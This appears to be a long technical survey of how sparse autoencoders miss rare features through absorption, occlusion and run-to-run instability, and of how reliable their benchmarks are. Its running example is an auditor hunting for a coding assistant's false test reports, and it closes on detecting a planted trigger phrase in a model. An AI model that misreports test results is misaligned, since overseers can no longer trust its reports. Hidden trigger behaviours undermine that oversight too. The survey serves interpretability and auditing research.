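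Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed a tendency of this kind, which they call occlusion, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model needs three attributes: which name appears once, which appears twice and their order. For each possible value of each attribute, they built a supervised feature by averaging the model's activations on prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average.

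SAEs trained on this task tended to learn the features with larger magnitudes, and Makelov and colleagues reproduced the tendency in toy models. Every prompt has a value for all three attributes, so they always occur together and none is rarer than the others. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that is common in its training data when other features have larger magnitudes.

Occlusion was avoidable, though. When Makelov and colleagues let three latents fire, one for each attribute, TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised features at changing one attribute inside the model while leaving the others alone. These SAEs were trained only on prompts of this type, and nobody knows the right number of active latents so precisely for a model's full range of text.

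In a TopK SAE, a weaker feature may even have its own decoder direction and still go undetected. If the false-report feature is only the 25th strongest on the inputs where it occurs and $k$ is 20, its latent will never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism to explain why removing latents that match a feature's direction sometimes has little specific effect. Across two SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the specificity of that effect was 0.66. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so this can only last if the latent sometimes reaches the top $k$ or training stops soon after it falls out.

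### When correlation harms recovery

The usual correlation coefficient is a poor guide to how much the recovery of a rare feature will suffer. In the coding example, the coefficient between the two features' on–off patterns is only 0.1. The two conditional rates are more informative. The reporting feature is present every time the false-report feature fires, while the false-report feature is present on only 1% of the reporting feature's firings.

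When the SAE has too few latents, the false-report feature has no latent because its 1% rate makes $p\,m^2$ too small. It would have none even if it fired independently at the same rate. Correlation only determines which common latent contains its trace. The features that lose most from hedging are fairly common ones with frequent companions. Weak correlations should do less damage because they make the blended component, $q - r$ in the one-latent calculation, small.

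The 100% rate matters when L0 is too low because, even if the false-report feature has its own latent, that latent can take on a large part of the reporting feature.

In the toy experiments, including the one with 50 randomly correlated features, correlation did no visible harm when the autoencoder had a latent for every feature and the correct L0. But the rarest feature there fired on 5% of inputs, and three of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed under the same two conditions even without correlation. Extra width also doesn't guarantee recovery of strictly nested features, such as the two in the coding example, because a sparsity penalty can cause absorption when features are nested.

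## What happens when a rare feature fires only alongside a common one?

Suppose an SAE has plenty of latents, and one of them detects the false-report feature. Every false report is also a report, so the SAE uses two latents on those inputs, one for each feature, but a sparsity penalty favours using only one. The false-report latent can include the reporting direction as well as its own, and the reporting latent can then stop firing on false reports. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this absorption.

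### How a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let $f_c$ be the direction of the common feature and $f_r$ that of the rare one. They are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1. Chanin and colleagues compare a family of SAEs that differ in one number, $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Common | $f_c - \delta f_r$ | $f_c$ |
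| Rare | $f_r$ | $f_r + \delta f_c$ |

When only the common feature is present, the common latent has activation 1 and the rare latent 0, whatever $\delta$ is. When both are present, the common latent has activation $1-\delta$ and the rare latent 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_c + (f_r + \delta f_c) = f_c + f_r$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. But the average sum of the activations, which an L1 penalty tries to lower, is

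$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{common alone}}$$

and that falls as $\delta$ rises. In the coding example, it goes from 0.0101 with no absorption to 0.0100 with full absorption. The gain is only 1%, but no other term in the loss opposes it. Rarity makes the incentive smaller without changing its sign, so a very rare feature may escape full absorption only because training stops first.

The rare latent's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises. If the SAE keeps decoder directions at length one, the latent's activation has to grow instead. On inputs with both features, the activations then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

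Under a penalty on the number of active latents, partial absorption gains nothing because both latents still fire, but full absorption reduces the count from two to one. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which lowers the error only if the input has more active features than places. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, trace the problem to SAEs treating each input separately. The usual loss does not keep a feature assigned to the same latent across inputs.

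The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only this family of SAEs and doesn't show that training moves through the family. Dorrell's conditions for L1 dictionary learning partly fill that gap by ruling out the clean pair of latents as an optimum.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for a general feature replaces several specific latents that would otherwise fire together. This would remove rare features from the dictionary. The replacement doesn't reduce the number of active latents when only one specific feature is active at a time.

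### What happens to the two latents

Under full absorption in the coding example, the two latents score as follows:

| Latent | Cosine with its own feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| False-report | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The false-report latent detects its feature perfectly but fails a recovery threshold of 0.8, because half of its squared length comes from the reporting feature. The reporting latent keeps the right direction but doesn't fire in 1% of the cases where its feature is present. A rare latent can absorb a whole common feature because the common feature is present every time the rare latent fires. The common latent misses only those few cases, so its scores hardly change.

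The cosine depends on the features' relative strengths. If the rare feature has strength $m_r$ and the common one $m_c$, the absorbing latent has a cosine of

$$\frac{m_r}{\sqrt{m_r^2 + m_c^2}}$$

with the rare feature. It passes 0.8 if the rare feature is at least a third stronger than the common one. If the rare feature is half as strong, the cosine is only 0.45. One latent can also absorb several common features. A false test report might come with features for reporting, for programming and for English prose, and a latent that absorbed all three at equal strength would have a cosine of 0.5 with its own feature.

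The 0.71 doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to detect false reports, because the latent fires on the right tokens. It matters for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding this latent's direction strengthens the reporting feature as much as the false-report feature. Deleting the latent's contribution on a false report removes both features. If the assistant then stops reporting results at all, the auditor has learned little about what makes it report falsely.

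The reporting latent still has a clean direction, so an auditor who knows which two latents are involved can remove the contamination by subtracting the false-report direction's component along the reporting direction. The correction is exact only if the two features are perpendicular in the model.

Finding the right pair is harder. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that existing methods call one latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. It argues that this test is necessary but insufficient, partly because latents that fire very often pass it as parents of many unrelated latents. Under full absorption, the test would instead reject the true parent, because the reporting latent never fires with the false-report latent.

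The missing 1% of firings can also badly mislead an auditor. Suppose she looks for false test reports by collecting and reading every token on which the reporting latent fires. Under full absorption, her sample contains no false reports, because those are exactly the tokens on which the latent doesn't fire.

The same thing could happen with a more general feature. If the model has a feature for deception, false test reports may be one of its rarer forms. A latent that seems to track deception could then fail to fire on false test reports because a more specific latent fires instead. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up by the same group, gives a deception latent as an example of where absorption is especially troubling, because nobody has the labels needed to find the cases it misses.

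### Absorption in toy SAEs

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all of strength 1. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, using an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept its decoder direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences. The latent for feature 1 now added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two latents remained perfect. The rare feature had its own latent and plenty of examples, so neither a shortage of latents nor a lack of data can explain the result.

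Further runs changed the features' strengths or let feature 1 sometimes fire alone. The table shows what the two latents did when both features were present. The rows on varying strength come from Chanin and colleagues, and the other rows come from the follow-up. The last column is one divided by the rare latent's activation. If decoder directions have length one, this is approximately the cosine between that latent and the rare feature.

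| Setting | Common latent | Rare latent | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, rare feature never alone | 0 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| Common feature's strength varies, now at 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Common feature's strength varies, now at 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Rare feature alone on 5% of its firings, weaker penalty | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Rare feature alone on 5% of its firings, stronger penalty | 0 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

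When the common feature's strength varies, one latent can't reproduce every ratio between the two features. The rare latent supplies about 0.78 of the common feature, and the common latent adds the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Strengths surely vary in a real model, so partial absorption may be the usual form. But the two features' strengths may also vary together, as a child's and its parent's do in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a dog-breed feature that fires more strongly when the dog feature does. The ratio would then be steadier and the common latent would have less to correct, so absorption should be closer to complete.

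The last two rows show that the rare feature doesn't have to be strictly nested. In the run with the stronger penalty, the rare latent fired at 0.70 when its feature occurred alone. Because the latent's direction is halfway between the two features, it reconstructs about half of the rare feature and adds about half of the absent common feature. The SAE trades this error on 5% of the rare feature's firings for using one latent on the other 95%.

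Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2, trained on data with 12 features. On average, 2.14 features were active at once, slightly more than the 2 latents the SAE could use, so the low L0 alone may have caused some of the mixing. The follow-up also found absorption among ten features in nine dimensions, which can't all be perpendicular, so absorption doesn't depend on perpendicular directions.

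### First letters in real SAEs

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model by studying first letters, a common kind of feature that they could check on any token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that letter from the model's activations. They then looked for matching latents in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs. None of these SAEs had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

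In one SAE from layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for forms of the word "short" fired instead. Switching off that latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the latent for a specific word carried the general spelling information that the model used.

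The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the letter direction as the main latent usually does. If the main latent's direction is the true "starts with S" direction, the "short" latent's cosine with it is about 0.2. Its cosine with everything specific to "short" is then about 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold.

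Absorption may do little damage to a rare latent's direction when the rare feature is much stronger than the common one. A word's identity, for example, is probably much stronger than its first letter. But a model's internal signal that a test report is false might be much weaker than its signal that it is reporting. The false-report latent would then point mostly along the reporting direction. Nobody has measured those strengths.

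Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they first found the main latents, allowing for harmless splits such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They counted a token as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents fired, and a single other latent had by far the largest causal effect and overlapped slightly with the probe. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that met these conditions.

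"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern by layer. They were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. Making an SAE wider is the obvious way to give rare features their own latents, but it also makes the latents for common features less reliable.

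These rates are probably underestimates because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, instead measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. Chanin's later audit of that suite excluded the absorption score because the score diagnoses one specific failure, so the audit doesn't show how noisy the score is.

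The first-letter test measures gaps in latents for common features. To judge a false-report latent, an auditor would need to know what share of rare latents are contaminated and by how much, which the test doesn't measure.

### Latents for combinations

Sparsity can also favour merging two features when neither depends on the other. Suppose the inputs describe coloured shapes. An SAE with one latent for "green" and another for "circle" uses two latents on a green circle, each with activation 1. An SAE with a latent for "green circle" uses one, with activation 1.41. Researchers call such combinations composed features. Five colours and three shapes need eight latents if the SAE represents them separately, but 15 if it has one for each combination.

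Toy SAEs do learn composed features. In one set-up, two colours and two shapes shared two dimensions, with the colours pointing in opposite directions and the shapes perpendicular to them. SAEs mostly learned the four combinations, even when the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. It's debatable whether that is a failure, because, as in the earlier example of four features in two dimensions, latents along the diagonals reconstruct every activation perfectly, and nothing in the activations identifies colour and shape as the true features. Because no colour or shape occurs alone here, the L1 penalty is even slightly lower along the diagonals. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the activations sum to 0.94 on average along the diagonals and 1.00 along the original directions.

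Composed features also compete with rare features for latents. Take two common features of strength 1 that occur together on 1% of inputs, and an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. If each already has its own latent, an extra latent for the combination lowers the average loss by

$$0.01 \times \left(0.59\,\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) \approx 0.00056$$

A first latent for a rare feature of the same strength lowers the loss by $p\,(1 - \lambda/2)^2 \approx 0.9\,p$. A latent for the combination therefore lowers the loss more whenever the rare feature fires on fewer than about one input in 1,600. The false-report feature fires on one in 10,000, so many combinations of features that the SAE already represents would lower the loss more, and a wider SAE might use its extra latents for those first.

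Spare latents cause this kind of merging in trained toy SAEs too. One L1 SAE had eight latents for four independent features that each fired on 20% of inputs. After training, two of the four spare latents were dead, one was a duplicate, and one represented two features together. When those two features occurred together, only the combined latent fired.

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to point in different directions. In a tied SAE, which uses the same weights for both, a latent halfway between $f_c$ and $f_r$ also responds to $f_c$ alone. In the follow-up's toy tests, tied SAEs recovered all the features, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although reconstruction was imperfect in that case.

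Tied SAEs learned clean features when they had more latents than features, but mixed features together when they had fewer. One had five latents for 20 features, two of which fired only alongside the feature with the largest $p\,m^2$. It represented these three features with two latents, both mixtures, and used the freed latent for a less important feature. This is closer to hedging than to absorption, and it is the more relevant case if language models always have more features than their SAEs have latents.

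### When activations alone cannot separate two features

Suppose that two features always fire together and that the strength of one is always $\rho$ times the strength of the other. Every activation they produce is then

$$a\,(f_c + \rho f_r)$$

where only the overall strength $a$ changes. The data contains a single direction. Any two vectors that add up to $f_c + \rho f_r$ explain it equally well, so no training method can recover the original pair, however many examples it has.

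The coding example is less extreme because 99% of reports are true. True reports contain $f_c$ alone and false ones contain $f_c + f_r$, so subtracting the first from the second gives $f_r$. But we can still describe the model in two ways. It may have one feature for reporting and another for falsity, or it may have two features that never occur together, one for true reports with direction $f_c$ and one for false reports with direction $f_c + f_r$. If strengths are fixed, both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly with two latents. The second, which is the absorbed dictionary, is sparser because only one latent is active on a false report instead of two. We can't tell from activations of this kind which description is right.

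More varied data can separate the two features. If the strengths of reporting and falsity vary independently, false reports spread across a plane instead of lying along one line. If the model uses the same falsity feature for other statements, such as a false claim to have read a file, those inputs show $f_r$ without $f_c$. A feature specific to false test reports would never appear in those inputs. Interventions can also help, as they did with "short", by showing whether later layers respond to one component of a latent separately from the rest.

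To find the false-report direction itself, an auditor could build four sets of examples that differ only in what the test log shows and what the assistant reports:

| | Log shows a pass | Log shows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reports a pass | True report | False report |
| Assistant reports a failure | False report | True report |

Comparing only the two cells in the top row would mix falsity with the presence of a failing log. Averaging the mean activations of the two false cells and subtracting the same average for the two true cells cancels the effects of the log and the wording, provided that these effects are additive. The result is the direction for falsity if the model represents both kinds of false report in the same way. By the earlier averaging argument, with thirty other active features, about 53 examples in each cell would give a cosine of 0.8 with the actual falsity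 direction.

Adding contrasting examples to the SAE's training data is less certain to work. In the toy run with the stronger penalty, 5% of the rare feature's firings occurred without the common one, and the SAE still absorbed the common feature.

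## Do dictionaries trained on real models miss rare concepts?

Although a language model's true features are unknown, researchers can count how often a word such as "beryllium" appears in a collection of text. They can then choose concepts of known frequency, run text containing them through the model and look for a latent that represents each one. This method is cruder than a synthetic test, but it tests rarity directly in a real model.

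### Named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs of different widths on activations from the model's middle layer, using an L1 penalty. Each SAE had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent fired on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not qualify, but one with the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" narrowly qualified.

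They then tested whether more frequent concepts were more likely to have a latent, using 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated frequency by searching for each name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while elements that were rare or absent did not. Wider SAEs covered rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

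| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues inferred that an SAE would need about a billion live latents to recover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

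They speculate that Zipf's law may explain this pattern. Under Zipf's law, the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ live latents covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, as in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the cut-off frequency is proportional to $1/N$. A Zipf distribution also has a heavier tail than the $i^{-1.5}$ distribution used in earlier examples. With a billion equally strong features, those beyond the 12 million most common would account for about a fifth of the summed $p\,m^2$. Missing rare features could therefore explain part of the variance that these SAEs failed to reconstruct.

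All three SAEs were trained on the same model, so if only the widest has a latent for an element, the model represented that element in some form and the narrower SAEs missed it. If even the widest SAE has no latent for an element, the reason is less clear. Its training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a concept rare in one was probably rare in the other, and Sonnet may never have learned a direction for it.

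Evidence from the London boroughs helps a little with this problem. Sonnet could list all of them, so it clearly has information about each one, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% in the widest SAE. The model may not give each borough its own direction. It could combine broader features instead, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

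The method may also have made coverage look worse than it was. The search covered only the top five of up to 300 latents active on a token, so it could have missed the right one if it ranked lower. Some of the latents counted as "dead" may just have been rare, since a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens had about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10 million tokens sampled for the count.

Nobody has shown that the rule holds for anything but single-word names, and a false test report has no such name to search for. If the rule did apply, the invented rate of one in 100 million tokens of web text would require about 100 million live latents, or nearly 300 million in total if 65% of them died. In the coding assistant's activations, where the feature fires once in 10,000 tokens, about 10,000 live latents might be enough, which is the appeal of specialised SAEs.

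### Wider dictionaries have less reliable latents

Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured reliability without using a description. A language model reads 15 passages on which a latent fires and writes 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. Sensitivity resembles recall, except that the latent's own examples define the concept.

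In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 and 0.85–0.87 at about a million, so the average share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for firing rate, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. Absorption is one likely cause.

Poor imitations by the language model don't seem to explain the misses. Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. Of the 1,347 latents with clear descriptions (an interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

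It is unclear how far the decline with width applies to rare latents. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and firing rate (−0.06), but they tested only latents with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in 133,000. They also left out latents that stopped firing when the text was shortened. These two filters removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The test therefore excluded the rarest latents, which are the main reason to build a million-latent SAE.

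### Safety concepts and the choice of L0

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treated safety as a domain of low-frequency concepts and looked for the SAE settings that produced the most latents for it. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents. For each query about a sensitive topic, a language model wrote a matching query without the sensitive concept. The researchers kept latents that fired often on the original queries and much less on the rewritten ones, then had another model describe each one.

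The table gives their results for one block in the middle of the model.

| Active latents per token ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. It had almost as many active latents as the activations have dimensions (2,048), so almost any set of directions would have reconstructed them well. At the other extreme, a $k$ of 20 yielded less than a third as many safety latents as a $k$ of 200. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that the L0 of many SAEs is too low. Weng and colleagues also found that the decoder directions became less similar to each other as $k$ rose to 500 and more similar beyond that, which is much like the behavior of $c_{\text{dec}}$.

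The study provides little evidence about rare concepts, though. Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, so these concepts were common in the training data. An SAE trained on ordinary web text could have far fewer latents for them.

The number of latents also overstates the number of concepts. Several latents had nearly the same description, such as "adult content tags". The descriptions were only moderately accurate. At $k = 200$, a model used the descriptions to predict activations, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.29 with the real activations.

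### Do rare latents change between training runs?

If an SAE learns rare features only by luck, a second SAE with a different random start should learn different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine TopK SAEs on the small open model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 latents. They counted a latent as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

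The first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. About 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Wider SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unshared latents were clearly meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, so the second SAE probably had no latent for those citations.

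Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on another part of Pythia 160M. They sorted the latents by firing rate and measured the cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
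| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rare latents therefore change more between runs on average, but similarity varied widely within the rarest group, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The overall similarity of about 0.8 is almost uninformative about this group, because it contains less than 1% of the latents. If all 127 latents in the group had a similarity of zero, the overall average would fall by only about 0.004.

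Paulo and Belrose found that the most common latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, but many unshared latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine. Rarity therefore can't be the only reason latents differ between runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared latents across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The difference is modest, and even the unstable latents fired, on average, 18 times as often as the false-report feature in the coding example.

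Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied largely the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the region occupied by the stable latents. The SAEs seem to represent this region with different axes, like the toy SAE that represented four features in two dimensions with diagonal latents. Deleting unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they deleted four times as many of them to offset their lower firing rate. But this result is an average over many latents, so a particular unstable latent could still be important.

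SAEs can be unstable across runs even when each run finds the true features. On synthetic data, Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were features. It had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features, but two runs had an MCC of only 0.77 with each other. The runs differed because the spare latents gave each one a choice of good matches.

When Song and colleagues gave an SAE only 80 latents for 800 features, the shortage of latents caused the differences between runs. The features came in ten groups of 80, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The formula they fitted to the results gives about 38 latents to the most common group and one or two to the rarest. An SAE can then represent only a couple of the rarest group's 80 features, and different runs may learn different ones.

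This second case gives an auditor a reason to train several SAEs and search all of them, although the search still won't find a feature that every run misses.

More training data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the percentage rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens.

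These figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs printed by Ghosh and colleagues, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from more examples or from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once, but both can't be true with a constant batch size. Rare features need more examples or longer training, so the latents that change late may plausibly represent them. But the percentages cover latents of all firing rates, so they can't confirm this.

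### A rarely firing latent may not represent a rare feature

These comparisons sort latents by how often they fire, which is only a proxy for how rare a feature is. Neel Nanda's 2023 replication of the experiment by Bricken and colleagues shows that this proxy can fail badly. More than half of the latents in his SAE formed a separate cluster with extremely low firing rates. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, so they were not thousands of different rare features.

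If latents share an encoder direction $v$, each one fires when

$$v \cdot x > t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the threshold of latent $j$. Every input that activates a latent with a high threshold then also activates all those with lower thresholds. Even 10,000 such latents only measure how far an activation lies along one direction. They can't tell 10,000 rare concepts apart.

Counting rarely firing latents therefore doesn't measure how many rare features an SAE has recovered. Comparing the latents' encoder directions would reveal a cluster like Nanda's, but a latent may also fire rarely because it covers only part of a common concept, which this comparison wouldn't always detect. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, for example, the single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into eleven in the largest.

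### Why benchmark scores cannot settle the question

Researchers usually judge SAEs by a set of standard scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs meaningful latents to score well. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some weights held at or near random values. One version had a frozen random decoder, and another had a frozen random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

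| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is the most informative because its interpretability score matched that of the fully trained SAE, even though it could probably recover hardly any features. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If the starting directions are spread evenly, the closest one to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, or an angle of 85 degrees. The constraint lets a latent turn by at most 37 degrees, so it can reach a cosine of only about 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold for recovery.

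These results don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn when each latent should fire, and one with a frozen encoder can learn what each latent adds to the reconstruction. The fully trained SAEs also did slightly better on three of the four scores. They may have recovered many more true features than the partly random ones, but these scores can't confirm that.

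Some of these differences are close to the noise in the tests. In a May 2026 audit of six of the standard tests in *SAEBench*, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds. Interpretability scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. For predicting labelled concepts, the threshold was 0.012 with five latents and 0.035 with one. If the tests run by Korznikov and colleagues were similarly noisy, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, but the prediction gap of 0.03 may not be.

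Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. Two tests failed this check badly. One measures whether deleting the latents for one category leaves others intact, and the other measures whether deleting latents can remove a classifier's bias. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs with three training runs each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

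The audit compared scores with true quality for 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Scores on the test that removes bias became negatively correlated with true quality when the test deleted many latents. The most reliable test overall was a version of concept prediction that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

Even that test is not validated for rare features. The SAEs in the audit had 4,096 latents, and Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about the other 12,288 features served as negative controls, on which even a good SAE should do poorly. MCC and F1, the measures of true quality, also exclude those features, so a score could track both measures perfectly without showing whether an SAE had learned any of the rarer features.

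Averaging would hide a rare failure even if one of the 113 datasets were about false test reports. Suppose one SAE predicts those reports perfectly from five latents, another does no better than chance, and the two score the same on the other 112 datasets. If the overall score is a plain average, their overall scores would differ by 0.5/113, or about 0.004, which is below Chanin's threshold of 0.008 for a reliable difference on this test.

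## Can a dictionary reveal a rare behaviour planted in a model?

To test SAEs on something rare in a real model, researchers can plant a behaviour that only certain inputs trigger, then check whether any latent responds to those inputs. They know which inputs those are, so they can calculate detection F1, but they can't measure direction recovery because the true direction is unknown.

### A phrase that switches the language

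*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with a harmless planted behaviour. When a fixed three-word phrase follows an English prompt, the model continues in French. A second phrase makes it continue in German. The phrases work up to 99% of the time.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on four billion tokens from each of three text mixtures. Examples containing a particular phrase made up about 0.02% of the first mixture, which matched the models' own training text, about 1% of the second, and none of the third.

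A latent for the phrase could fire far less often than those shares suggest. If each example filled a 1,024-token context and contained the phrase once, the first mixture would include about 800 occurrences, or one per five million tokens. But a latent that kept firing on the text after the phrase could be active on up to one token in 5,000. Depending on which rate is closer, the phrase is somewhere between twice as common as the false-report feature in the coding example and 500 times rarer.

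Antoun and colleagues scored each latent by comparing its firing on the last token of the phrase, in 5,000 prompts, with its firing on ordinary translation requests and on about 100 million tokens of general text. Without the translation requests, a latent for translating into French could be mistaken for a detector of the phrase. They looked only at the last token because earlier work on these models had shown that the phrase's effect passes through that position. An auditor wouldn't know which position to check. The score also excludes the tokens that follow the phrase, so a latent that fires on those as well doesn't lower its score.

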